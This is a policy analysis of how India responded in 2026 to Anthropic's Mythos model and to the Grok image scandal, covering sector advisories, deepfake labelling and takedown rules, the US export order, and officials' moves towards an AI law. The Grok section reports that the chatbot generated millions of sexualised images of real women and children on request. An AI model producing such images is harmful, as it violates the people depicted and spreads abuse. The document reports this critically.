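
| Public action in 2026 | Finance | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Ministers meet the sector about Mythos | 23 April | None known |
| Sector advisory on AI-driven attacks | RBI, 27 April and 1 June; SEBI, 5 May | None known |
| Deadline for boards to report gaps | 30 June | None known |
| New general cybersecurity rules | RBI, 31 July | CEA, by the end of August |
| Official warning of AI-driven attacks under way | CERT-In, 5 November | None known |

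Differences in risk explain only part of this gap. The public tests in April gave slightly more support to fears about banks, but a newer version of Mythos completed AISI's industrial simulation in May, and no visible change in the power sector followed. It seems more important that the alarm reached India through finance ministers and central bankers, and that the RBI has supervisors who routinely give banks orders and check that they follow them. Responsibility for the grid's computers is spread over more bodies, some of which had recently lacked staff and legal authority.

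The unnamed official's two examples in Mint's account therefore deserve different weight. Several public bodies shared the worry about finance, and it led to specific demands on banks and market firms. For energy, there is little beyond one reported instruction.

The timing and content of these steps also bear on the claim that Mythos was driving India towards tighter AI rules. The ministers met the banks ten days after MeitY issued the memoranda, and the regulators made their demands later still. RBI and SEBI, neither of which has a seat on AIGEG, acted through their existing roles as sector regulators. They placed new duties on possible victims of an attack and their suppliers, but none on Anthropic or any other developer of frontier models. This matched the approach set out in the Guidelines, which made each regulator responsible for AI in its own sector. In November, IT ministry sources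 still defended that arrangement, telling the news agency PTI that regulators could be "a little tight" in critical sectors, but that if MeitY became tight, "it affects everyone".

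## AI-generated content on social media as the other stated cause

MeitY had much more power over social media platforms than over a foreign developer like Anthropic. Its rules specifically for AI-generated images, video and sound took effect on 20 February 2026. It had also just used its older powers against X over explicit images from Grok. Mint's second official mentioned those images before mentioning Mythos.

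### The Grok images

According to Fortune (2026), the trouble began after Grok Imagine, an image generator, launched in 2025. In late December, X users started asking Grok's account to alter photos of real women and children by removing their clothes, putting them in bikinis or posing them sexually. The results appeared publicly. The New York Times' *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) counted more than 4.4 million Grok images in nine days and estimated that at least 41%, or 1.8 million, sexualised women.

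The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, estimated a higher total of about 3 million sexualised images, including 23,000 of children, extrapolating from a random sample of 20,000 images from 29 December to 9 January, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. The newspaper's estimate covered only women and a shorter period, which may explain much of the difference. Both estimates are for Grok's output worldwide, so they don't show how many people in India were victims.

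On 2 January, MeitY wrote to X about its "failure to observe statutory due diligence obligations", The Tribune's *MeitY writes to X over "misuse of Grok AI" for obscene content* reported. Members of Parliament had complained, and people were using fake accounts and altered photos to target women. MeitY told X to remove the material immediately, gave X's chief compliance officer 72 hours to report back, and threatened "strict legal consequences", according to The Wire's *Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology Orders X to Remove Obscene Content* (2026). The report had to cover Grok's technical safeguards and X's action against posts and accounts.

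In its reply, X blamed users' prompts for most of the objectionable content and said it was ready to act against those users, according to Storyboard18 (2026). MeitY sent a second notice because X had not explained how it would prevent Grok from making such images, Outlook Business' *Grok Content Concerns* reported. The ministry had a good point, because at the nonprofit's estimated rate of 190 a minute, Grok produced about 34,000 sexualised images every three hours, far more than victims could report one at a time.

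By 11 January, X had blocked about 3,500 posts and deleted more than 600 accounts, according to The Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk's X 'Admits' Mistake Over Grok Obscenity*. The newspaper's government sources also said that X had admitted its mistake, but only the government's side reported this. X restricted the image feature on 14 January, but Engadget reported that the separate Grok app could still undress people in photos. The restriction can't be credited to MeitY alone, since Britain, the European Union, France, Malaysia and Brazil had also condemned the images or demanded action. Sinha's (2026) *India Cautiously Locks Horns with X Over Grok ‘Undressing’ Controversy* described India's approach as cautious, and there is no sign that MeitY carried out its legal threat.

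The official quoted by Mint spoke of "two controversies" over explicit content but did not identify them. The flood of images around the New Year was almost certainly one. The other may have been an earlier round of complaints, since MeitY had already summoned X executives at the end of 2025, according to Storyboard18. Or the official may have counted the two notices separately, in which case both controversies were one episode. ThePrint published an opinion piece, apparently in 2025, about who is liable for what Grok writes, but that dispute was about speech in general and fits Mint's description less well.

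### The rules in force since February

MeitY had started drafting rules on AI-generated content before the Grok images appeared. It published the draft on 22 October 2025, according to SFLC.in's *SFLC Initial Comments on 2026 SGI Rules* (2026). The draft required a label covering at least 10% of an image, or the first 10% of an audio clip, as Outlook Business' *Govt Tightens Grip on Deepfakes, Drafts Rules for AI Transparency* (2025) reported. One of the best-known deepfakes at the time showed Nirmala Sitharaman, the finance minister who later warned banks about Mythos. MeitY issued the final rules on 10 February 2026 and gave companies ten days to comply.

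The rules apply to "synthetically generated information". *The Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules*, a page on the government portal Vikaspedia, explains that this means pictures, videos or recordings that someone has used a computer to create or alter so that they appear real, and that show a person or event in a way viewers are likely to mistake for the real thing. A convincing clone of a minister's voice would count, but an obvious cartoon of the minister would not. Routine editing, such as colour correction or noise reduction, is exempt if it doesn't change the meaning.

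The definition mostly excludes text. The Indian law firm JSA (2026) concludes that written answers and computer code from AI tools may not be covered unless they result in a false document or electronic record. An exploit written by Mythos is computer code, so these rules would hardly affect it.

Suppose that someone uses an online AI tool to make a realistic video of a flood that never happened, for a disaster drill, and posts it on a large social media platform. The rules then work as follows:

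1. The company offering the tool must have technical measures to stop people from making unlawful content with it.
2. Since this video is lawful, the company must label it prominently and embed metadata, which is information stored inside the file, with an identifier that helps to trace where the video came from.
3. Before publication, the platform must ask the uploader whether the video is AI-generated.
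4. The platform must check the answer with automated tools or other suitable technical measures.
5. If the uploader's answer or the check shows that the video is synthetic, the platform must display it with a prominent label.

Platforms must remove unlawful content within three hours of a court order or a reasoned notice from an authorised government officer, down from 36 hours. This limit covers all unlawful posts, including genuine photographs and ordinary text. For complaints about nudity, sexual acts, impersonation or altered images, the limit fell from 24 hours to two. A platform that breaks the rules can lose its protection from liability for what its users post.

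The October draft had kept the limit at 36 hours, according to a statement by the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, in NewsClick's *New IT Rules Violate Digital Rights* (2026). MeitY therefore shortened it to three hours between October and February, and the Grok affair fell in the middle of that period. The two-hour limit also covers the kind of image that Grok's users had made. This is stronger evidence for Grok's influence than the AIGEG and TPEC memoranda provide for Mythos's, but it is indirect, because other deepfakes could have had the same effect. MeitY also relaxed one requirement by dropping the 10% minimum size for labels.

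### The drafts of spring 2026

On 30 March, eight days before Anthropic announced Mythos, MeitY published a further package of draft changes. It added a proposal on labels on 21 April and extended the deadline for comments from 29 April to 7 May, according to ThePrint. Videos would need a "continuous and clearly visible display" of the label throughout, according to the wording quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *Govt Proposes Stricter AI Norms* (2026). A notice in the opening seconds would no longer be enough. This would help when someone shares a clip cut from the middle of a labelled video. Audio would need only a clear disclosure at the start.

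Shivangi Nadkarni wrote in her late April column for IAPP that labels "must now" be continuous, but that requirement was only a proposal and does not appear to have taken effect by early December. Prokerala's *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI‑generated deepfakes; mandates faster takedown* (2026) reports that on 6 August Jitin Prasada described the rules to the lower house in their February form, with clear labels and traceable metadata.

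Another proposal, which could matter more for AI policy, would require platforms to comply with MeitY's advisories, clarifications and codes of practice or risk legal action. An official said in August that the ministry might bring this rule into force separately, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026). If it did, platforms would find it much harder to ignore an advisory like the one of March 2024, which required permission for untested AI models. MeitY could then impose something close to licensing on platforms without needing an AI law. It had proposed this power before Mythos was public.

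### Censorship and the case for speed

The Editors Guild of India and DIGIPUB, an association of digital news publishers, saw the spring drafts as a threat to press freedom and called for their "unconditional withdrawal". The Software Freedom Law Centre, India (SFLC.in), a digital rights group, warned of "unprecedented amounts of digital censorship". SFLC.in did not oppose all regulation of deepfakes, and its comments on the October draft had called the ministry's aim "commendable" while objecting to parts of the text.

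The Internet Freedom Foundation argued that the three-hour limit would turn platforms into "rapid fire censors". The incentives support this argument. A platform that leaves up a post after an official notice risks losing its legal protection, but under the rules it doesn't risk that protection by removing content to comply with them, even with automated tools. A cautious company with three hours to decide whether a satirical video is unlawful will usually delete it, even though the person who posted it may have a good defence.

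The government replied that platforms already had the technology to act quickly and that the deadline was "not something beyond their capability", ThePrint reported. That may be true of deleting a post, but judging whether it is lawful is harder and can depend on facts the platform doesn't have. The two-hour limit for complaints about intimate images is much easier to defend than the three-hour limit for everything an official considers unlawful. A woman whose altered photo is spreading can suffer serious harm in a day and a half, and a moderator seldom needs to investigate much before removing it.

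Later figures give the critics some support. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, restricted 5.44 million pieces of content in India under local law in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta’s India content restrictions jump 131-fold to 5.44 million* (2026). Only Indonesia had more. The new deadlines, which applied for just over four of those six months, may have contributed to the 131-fold increase, but the total doesn't show how much of the content was AI-generated or how much was lawful.

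In early December, MeitY responded to part of the criticism by asking platforms to show users the takedown notices that affect them, including the alleged violation, according to Hindustan Times' *Tell users about takedown notices* (2026). This would let people know what to challenge, but it doesn't cover orders under the government's separate power to block content on grounds such as national security. Because the request is only an advisory, the proposed rule that critics fear would also strengthen this protection for users.

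### Harm done and ability shown

When the official spoke to Mint in April, Grok's images had already harmed real people, and officials could count the posts that X had blocked. No Indian bank or power company was known to have suffered an attack involving Mythos, and the case against it rested on tests. The Grok affair was therefore stronger evidence that something had gone wrong and needed a response.

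Mythos was still important because the possible damage was larger than from AI-generated images and could reach millions of people who had never used an AI model, though its probability was much less certain. A government can still do some good by removing bad images after people complain, but it would be reckless to wait for a successful attack on a payment system before preparing for one.

Indian rules could also do more about Grok than about Mythos. X operates in India, has a compliance officer to whom MeitY could send a 72-hour demand, and could change how Grok worked. MeitY had no such leverage over Mythos, which was not on general sale, or over a foreign attacker using it. Losing legal protection for users' posts is an effective threat against a platform that publishes them, but it means little to a company whose model might help someone break into a bank.

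It is also unclear which AI services the platform rules cover. According to ANI's *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026), the government told Parliament on 29 July that whether a chatbot is legally an "intermediary", meaning a service that handles other people's information, depends on what the service does. Grok was producing images inside a social network, so MeitY could at least hold X responsible for them. The same rules would be harder to apply to a tool for examining software.

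MeitY's first questions to Anthropic nevertheless resembled its questions to platforms. Kaur reported that the ministry asked how such tools generate outputs and handle "sensitive or misleading content", and that authorities were also looking at bias and misuse. These questions suit a public chatbot but have little to do with a model that finds flaws in banking software. Officials may have been applying the regulation they knew best to a new problem, or Kaur's sources may have described the talks imprecisely.

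### Whether Grok could have been enough

Concern about AI-generated content on social media largely explains India's rules on labels and removal deadlines. Concern about deepfakes had already led to the October draft, the Grok affair gave MeitY a strong reason to tighten it, and the package of 30 March also came before Mythos. Mythos adds almost nothing to that explanation. But the Grok affair can't explain the warnings to banks in April and May, which dealt with software flaws and break-ins.

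The harder case is the broader change that Mint's officials predicted, away from the light-touch approach and perhaps towards an AI law. Tech Policy Press' *Analyzing Regulatory Gaps Revealed by India’s Response to the Grok Debacle* argued that light-touch rules and industry self-regulation lead to episodes like this one. Policy Circle's *Grok episode* argued instead that India already had laws against such misuse but had enforced them unevenly. X's removals after MeitY's notices support Policy Circle's view, because the ministry got results under the older rules. But the images had spread for days by then, and MeitY needed two notices to press X on prevention.

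The government did not treat Grok as a reason for an AI law that winter. On 21 January, a week after X restricted the feature, *India bets big on existing laws to regulate AI* (Patel, 2026) described India as rejecting a standalone law in favour of a light-touch approach. By early February, S. Krishnan had said that the government was not ruling out such a law but that it was not yet time for one, according to a press report on LexisNexis. MeitY then tightened the rules for platforms instead.

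If officials really had become more willing to consider a general law by April, the Grok affair was probably not the only reason, since they had known about it for three months. Mythos and the parliamentary committee's call for AI legislation in March may also have contributed. But the MeitY official whom Hindustan Times quoted in April still gave almost the same answer as Krishnan had before Mythos appeared.

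## What officials said on the record after April 2026

That answer changed within two months. By 11 June 2026 Vaishnaw was saying that India needed a new law for AI, and on 3 July Krishnan said the time had probably come for separate legislation. Vaishnaw chairs AIGEG and Krishnan chairs TPEC, so their statements are a better guide to policy than the anonymous remarks of April. Their statements support the suggestion by Mint's second official that India might eventually have an AI law. They give much less support to that official's reasons, because neither Vaishnaw nor Krishnan cited Mythos when arguing for a law, at least in the remarks newspapers reported between June and October.

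### From a wake-up call to a draft law

The first official mention of Mythos after April that bears on general policy is an article titled "Mythos wake-up call: Questions India must answer". NITI Aayog, the government think tank whose chief executive sits on AIGEG, lists it under 20 May without an author's name. The article may have appeared elsewhere first, because NITI Aayog seems to post articles in batches (three others share the date 13 April). The title shows that a body close to AIGEG was paying attention to the model. But it doesn't call for legislation, and the questions could just as well be about old software or India's lack of comparable models.

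Vaishnaw gave his interview to the news agency PTI in the second week of June. According to IAPP, which dates the remark to 11 June, he said the world of AI was "very different from the world when the (Information Technology) Act was enacted", in 2000. He also said the government was talking to industry and would try to balance innovation and regulation, as The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026) later reported. His reason, the age of the law, is fair, but it was equally fair in 2023, when MeitY was planning a Digital India Act and Vaishnaw told Parliament that the government was not considering a law on AI, as PTI reported.

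Krishnan had moved further towards supporting a separate AI law. In December 2025 he told an industry meeting that he preferred to avoid a new law "unless you absolutely have to", according to PTI's *Govt prefers existing laws over new regulations to govern AI* (2025). He thought the laws on data protection and intellectual property already covered many of the problems, though he warned that the government would act if AI caused harm. On 3 July he said that MeitY had used existing law to deal with concerns about AI, "but now, probably the time has come to look at a separate legislation". He said MeitY could prepare a draft, but he could not say when a law would come out.

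Newspapers reported these remarks in different contexts. The Pioneer followed them with background on deepfakes and the three-hour removal limit for platforms. Kumar (2026), in *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns*, reported that Krishnan was speaking on the sidelines of a Confederation of Indian Industry cybersecurity event. Kumar wrote that existing law had been enough for early concerns such as deepfakes and labour issues, but that new threats might require something more. This is the closest that either Krishnan or Vaishnaw came to citing hacking as a reason for the law.

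The connection is not very close, since Krishnan was answering questions at a cybersecurity event, where anyone would talk about cybersecurity. That day he also discussed VPN providers that avoid registering in India, and three Chinese apps that people had misused to switch off battery-powered rickshaws. These subjects had little to do with frontier models. The rickshaw apps had a remote shutdown feature, so nobody needed an advanced AI model to abuse them.

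On 9 July Krishnan said that the government would hold discussions with different groups and begin drafting. Ten days later the news agency IANS published remarks he had made to the television channel NDTV Profit (*India working on balanced AI regulatory framework with safeguards, innovation in focus*, 2026). He wanted "safeguards and guardrails that AI platforms must follow" but did not want to stifle innovation. He warned that designing such a law would take time because the technology moved so fast. He also made a new argument about the United States.

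### The American order of June

A US ban that began on 12 June led Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Commerce Department imposed it through export controls, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (Chan, 2026) reported that the government cited a national security concern without specifying it. The order applied to non-Americans even inside the United States. Access returned on 1 July.

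This raised the fear that an Indian company relying on a powerful model for its own work, perhaps to check its software for flaws, could lose it overnight because of a decision in Washington. In April, officials had worried instead that an attacker would use such a model against an Indian bank. Better defences at the bank would reduce that danger but would not restore a company's access to the model.

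The order cannot have influenced Vaishnaw's interview, which he gave no later than 11 June. It could have influenced Krishnan, who called for separate legislation two days after access returned. But his reported remarks that day do not mention the order, and when he brought up American policy later in July, he cited it as a precedent. "The loudest voice against AI regulation was from the US", he told NDTV Profit, but the US was now regulating access to some frontier models.

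Krishnan's argument is a good answer to the objection that regulation would leave India out of step with the world's leading AI power, but it is weaker support for any particular Indian law. The American government was deciding who could use models made in its own country, whereas India would mostly be setting conditions for models made elsewhere. India also has less room to impose conditions when it has to ask for access, since a foreign developer could respond by keeping its best models out of the Indian market.

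Indian commentators mostly concluded instead that India depended too much on foreign technology, and several had said so before the order. In *The Mythos Factor*, published on 1 May, Arun (2026) argued that India had to build its own frontier AI, and cited Mythos and the blockade of the Strait of Hormuz together as reasons for greater independence in technology and energy. Meghna Pradhan's 20 May brief for MP-IDSA described an "asymmetry in access" to abilities like those of Mythos. After the order, Business Today's *India’s AI dream runs on a stack it does not control* (2026) extended the complaint to foreign computing power and software frameworks. The order strengthened the argument by showing that Washington would cut off foreign users.

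Prime Minister Narendra Modi was less direct, telling a technology conference in Paris on 18 June that "for India, AI means all inclusive" and speaking of democratising technology. Shivangi Nadkarni, writing for IAPP, thought the message significant given recent events around access to models. It may have been, but Modi was repeating a theme from his own summit in February. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, was much plainer. According to Chan, he said the Anthropic episode showed a need to "build out and diversify".

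An AI law could only partly address India's dependence on foreign models, because no Indian statute can oblige the US government to permit an export. India could require banks and other essential services to keep a fallback in case a foreign model becomes unavailable, but reducing the dependence would mostly take diplomacy, domestic models and computing power. According to IAPP, the government had identified 20 proposals for Indian models by late July, 12 of them for large language models.

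### The paper promised in October

On 8 October, at the launch of a World Bank report, Vaishnaw said the government would publish a consultation paper within 30 days as the basis for AI regulations. According to Business Standard's *Govt to release draft AI regulation paper within 30 days* (2026), the draft regulations would cover safety and security, a "human-first approach", inclusion, and worker retraining. The plan therefore also covered jobs, which account for much of AIGEG's written remit.

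Vaishnaw called safety "the most important point" and described deepfakes in more detail than any other harm. He said people believe them and "get lured into doing wrong things", according to IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026). IANS also mentioned cyberattacks in its own summary of his view that industry should be mainly responsible for dealing with the risks. The speech alone would probably give the impression that deepfakes had prompted the paper.

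He was also less committed to legislation than the headlines implied. He said that AI could not be regulated "by just having a law" and that industry would have to do most of the work. He wanted a "techno-legal approach", which combines legal duties with technical tools. For deepfakes, this could mean requiring labels on synthetic videos and using software to detect unlabelled ones. Such tools would do little against a hacker abroad. On 22 January, before Anthropic announced the model, *India adopts 'techno-legal' approach to regulate AI, minister says* (Patel, 2026) reported Vaishnaw saying much the same.

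The most concrete control he announced in October was a government-approved list of companies, which would be the only ones allowed to bid for AI projects in central and state departments. This needed no AI law and would give officials influence over what the public sector buys. In the same speech he spoke of adding 10,000 specialised AI chips to the more than 38,000 already in a public programme, and of developing Indian chips for running trained models. These plans would reduce dependence on foreign suppliers, though he did not cite that dependence as a reason for regulation.

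At a summit in New Delhi on 23 October, Vaishnaw went further and said that AI's risks now warranted a law and additional regulation. He listed banking, manufacturing, services, finance and insurance as sectors adopting AI quickly, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026). Energy was not on the list, and finance was there because it was using AI, which is a different concern from an outsider's attack on a bank. EconoTimes called the remarks a change in the government's position and said he "did not say what prompted it".

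Vaishnaw also wanted the three or four countries with the strongest AI industries to agree on principles for evaluating the technology. He probably counted India among them, since in January he had rejected the International Monetary Fund's description of the country as "second-tier". Avirup Bose had suggested that India wanted a say in how AI is regulated, and Vaishnaw's remark fits that motive better than it fits a fear of hackers.

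By then the promised timeline had changed from 30 days to "the coming weeks". The Malayalam newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026) said in its headline that a law would come soon, but the consultations it described had not yet begun.

### Why the paper is late

The 30 days ended on 7 November. On 6 December Hindustan Times reported that the paper was still delayed and that MeitY cited developments in advanced AI models. The newspaper put the delay in the context of global concerns over AI and encryption, the scrambling of data that keeps payments and messages private. Unlike the software flaws behind April's alarm, which can be repaired one program at a time, a weakness in a widely used encryption method could force banks, payment networks and phone makers to replace it in all their products.

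MeitY's explanation is believable. Officials drafting rules for the models of early October would have had reason to revise them by December, and Krishnan had said in July that keeping the law up to date with the technology would be hard. But models will keep improving, so the same explanation could justify a delay at almost any time. Officials can also use a consultation paper to ask how a law should adapt to new abilities before they decide.

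Ordinary slowness may be part of the explanation. A separate government committee on AI and copyright finished its first working paper in December 2025 and promised a second within two months. It had not prepared the second by October 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026). On 8 October, Vaishnaw said he would "request the department" to produce the consultation paper, which suggests that work on it had not gone far in the three months since Krishnan announced that drafting would begin.

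The ministry's explanation is nevertheless the most direct official link so far between advanced models and the proposed law, which those models slowed down.

| Date in 2026 | Who | Position | Reason reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 11 June | Vaishnaw | India needs a new AI law | The Information Technology Act is too old |
| 3 July | Krishnan | Time to look at separate legislation | New threats that existing law may not cover |
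| 9 July | Krishnan | Consultation and drafting will begin | None |
| 19 July | Krishnan | Guardrails that don't stifle innovation | Opinion abroad, including the US limits on access |
| 8 October | Vaishnaw | Consultation paper within 30 days | Safety, mainly deepfakes; also jobs and skills |
| 23 October | Vaishnaw | A law is now warranted | AI's risks in general |
| 6 December | MeitY | Paper delayed | Developments in advanced models |

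### Did Mythos start the shift?

The timing is the best argument that Mythos influenced the minister's change of position. On 21 April an unnamed MeitY official was still telling Hindustan Times that dedicated legislation was unnecessary for now. Seven weeks later Vaishnaw, the minister, wanted a new law. In between, ministers had called in the banks over Mythos, Krishnan had said publicly that its release made the threat to cybersecurity clear, regulators had issued their warnings, and MeitY had opened talks with Anthropic. The Grok affair was months old by then. Vaishnaw's own reason, the age of a law passed in 2000, cannot explain why he changed his position in June. Something else must have affected the timing, and Mythos was the AI issue his ministry had most visibly been working on.

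Officials also had reasons not to name Mythos. They were asking Anthropic for access to the model and might not have wanted to present the company as the cause of a new law. A general justification would also attract wider support than one based on a single product.

Some evidence suggests that the shift was already under way before Anthropic announced Mythos. In December 2024 Vaishnaw told the lower house that the government was "open to the idea" of an AI law but that it would need a lot of consensus, according to NDTV's *Government Open To New Law On AI Regulation*. The Guidelines of 2025 left room for new laws, and a parliamentary committee asked for one in March 2026. Ministries are normally expected to answer such committees within three months, so MeitY would have had to consider its position by about June even without the announcement. On 3 July, Krishnan described the decision as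 the continuation of a policy. He said that he and Vaishnaw had always planned to look at regulation when the time was right, and that "it appears that the time is getting right".

*Laws to Mitigate the Risks of AI* (2026), published in the government magazine New India Samachar, offers only weak support for this view. It appeared in the second March issue, three weeks before Mythos, and said it was "necessary to enact laws" against threats such as bias, misinformation and deepfakes. Although this reads like an announcement of new laws, the article went on to describe laws India already had, including the Information Technology Act of 2000 and the criminal code of 2023.

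The two explanations are compatible because whether the government would act and when it would act are separate questions. It had accepted since at least 2024 that an AI law might come. Between April and June it seems to have decided it wanted one sooner, and Mythos is the most likely single reason, though no named official has confirmed this. After 12 June the model's effect is much harder to isolate, because the American order, Krishnan's conversations with foreign governments and the momentum of his own announcements were all pushing in the same direction.

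In July, Bose, Paladugu and Sharma (2026) suggested that the "Mythos saga" had possibly prompted the shift. By then the American order, which covered Mythos 5 among other models, was a few weeks old, so the phrase may refer to the April announcement, the June withdrawal, or both. Their remark is therefore poor evidence that the original model's hacking ability changed Indian policy, since being denied access to a model is an equally good reason to feel excluded from decisions.

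### Who still defends the light touch

Bose and colleagues explain the origins of the law but do not want it. They think a broad statute would come too early, because Indian companies are still experimenting with AI, and would add to what they call "regulatory clutter". The data protection law already overlaps with the work of the competition regulator, and a bill on digital competition may restrict companies further. They would prefer experts in each sector to write its rules.

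Their point about timing is reasonable for harms that come from Indian companies' use of AI, such as a lender's biased credit model, but not for hacking. The danger from hacking doesn't depend on how widely Indian businesses have adopted AI, because an attacker can use it to steal from a cooperative bank that has never bought an AI product. That doesn't mean a broad AI law would help the bank, which probably needs better software and staff more urgently.

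They also report that Krishnan said the current framework was not working. In the two newspaper accounts of 3 July, however, he said existing law had been adequate so far but might not remain so. The difference matters because a government that thinks its laws have failed has a reason to replace them, while one that expects new problems can add to them gradually.

Indra Chourasia, who advises financial clients at Tata Consultancy Services, a large Indian IT company, defends the policy in *Is India's Light Touch the Smartest Way to Govern AI?* (2026). He accepts that regulators had good reason to be alarmed by Mythos, and that limits on who could use Mythos 5, Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 added uncertainty. But he thinks India's mix of national principles and sector rules allows innovation while reducing risk, provided that supervisors become more demanding. He says they should make boards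 answerable for AI, require firms to disclose incidents and outside suppliers, and look for single points of failure before an attacker finds them.

Chourasia would not give smaller firms easier terms. This makes sense for security, because a small broker connected to a stock exchange can be a way into the larger system, though it departs from the usual light-touch concern about burdening startups. He also writes that SEBI's advisory after Mythos largely repeated its existing guidelines, and that its 2025 consultation on responsible AI had made little progress. This helps critics of the policy, because a law with fixed duties and dates looks more attractive if sector regulators are that slow.

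There is some evidence for putting defences ahead of legislation. According to IAPP's summary of IBM's 2026 study of data breaches, a breach cost Indian organisations an average of 213 million rupees if they used AI and automation extensively in their security, and 316 million if they used neither. The first group probably also had more staff and newer systems, which may explain part of the difference, but the figures still suggest that banks and power companies could reduce their losses without waiting for Parliament to legislate.

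Some arguments for a dedicated law have nothing to do with hacking. Nadkarni thinks it could bring structure to the growing number of principles, sector requirements and court decisions. On 24 July, for example, the Delhi High Court refused the news agency ANI an interim order against OpenAI over the use of ANI's reports to train models. On 5 August, the Bombay High Court ordered platforms to remove deepfakes of a minister and asked why people had to go to court over clearly abusive material. A statute could answer such questions for everyone without waiting for somebody to sue. This could help considerably with copyright and deepfakes without making payment systems any safer.

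### What the two bodies have produced

By early December, neither AIGEG nor TPEC appeared to have published a report, guideline or recommendation. There was no public record that either had met, though they may well have done so in private. Both have members senior enough to influence policy without publishing anything, and their memoranda set no date for a first report.

The statements by named officials describe little role for the two bodies in the proposed law. In July Krishnan spoke of what his ministry could draft, and in October Vaishnaw said he would ask his department for the paper. Krishnan and Vaishnaw also chair the two bodies, so they could have taken advice there without mentioning it. But Aashish Aryan, who reported in April that AIGEG would push for a single legal framework, described the group in his Business Standard story on the October promise only as a coordinating body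 that MeitY had set up earlier in the year.

Other work that would suit the bodies seems to be happening elsewhere. Krishnan said in July that ministries had sent about 762 suggestions for using AI since the February summit. AIGEG could sort these into "deploy", "pilot" and "defer", but there is no report that it has begun. According to IAPP, the government listed 13 projects under its safe AI programme in late July, in areas such as bias, privacy, deepfake detection and risk assessment. Those areas do not include testing whether a model can break into computers.

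The clearest sign of high-level discussion of Mythos came on 5 June, when RBI deputy governor Swaminathan Janakiraman said that models of this class were being discussed at the central bank and in an inter-regulatory forum, IAPP reported. The forum was probably not AIGEG, since the RBI has no seat on it.

The officials cited by Mint had expected the two bodies' recommendations to differ significantly from the Guidelines. Eight months after MeitY created the bodies, no recommendations have been published.
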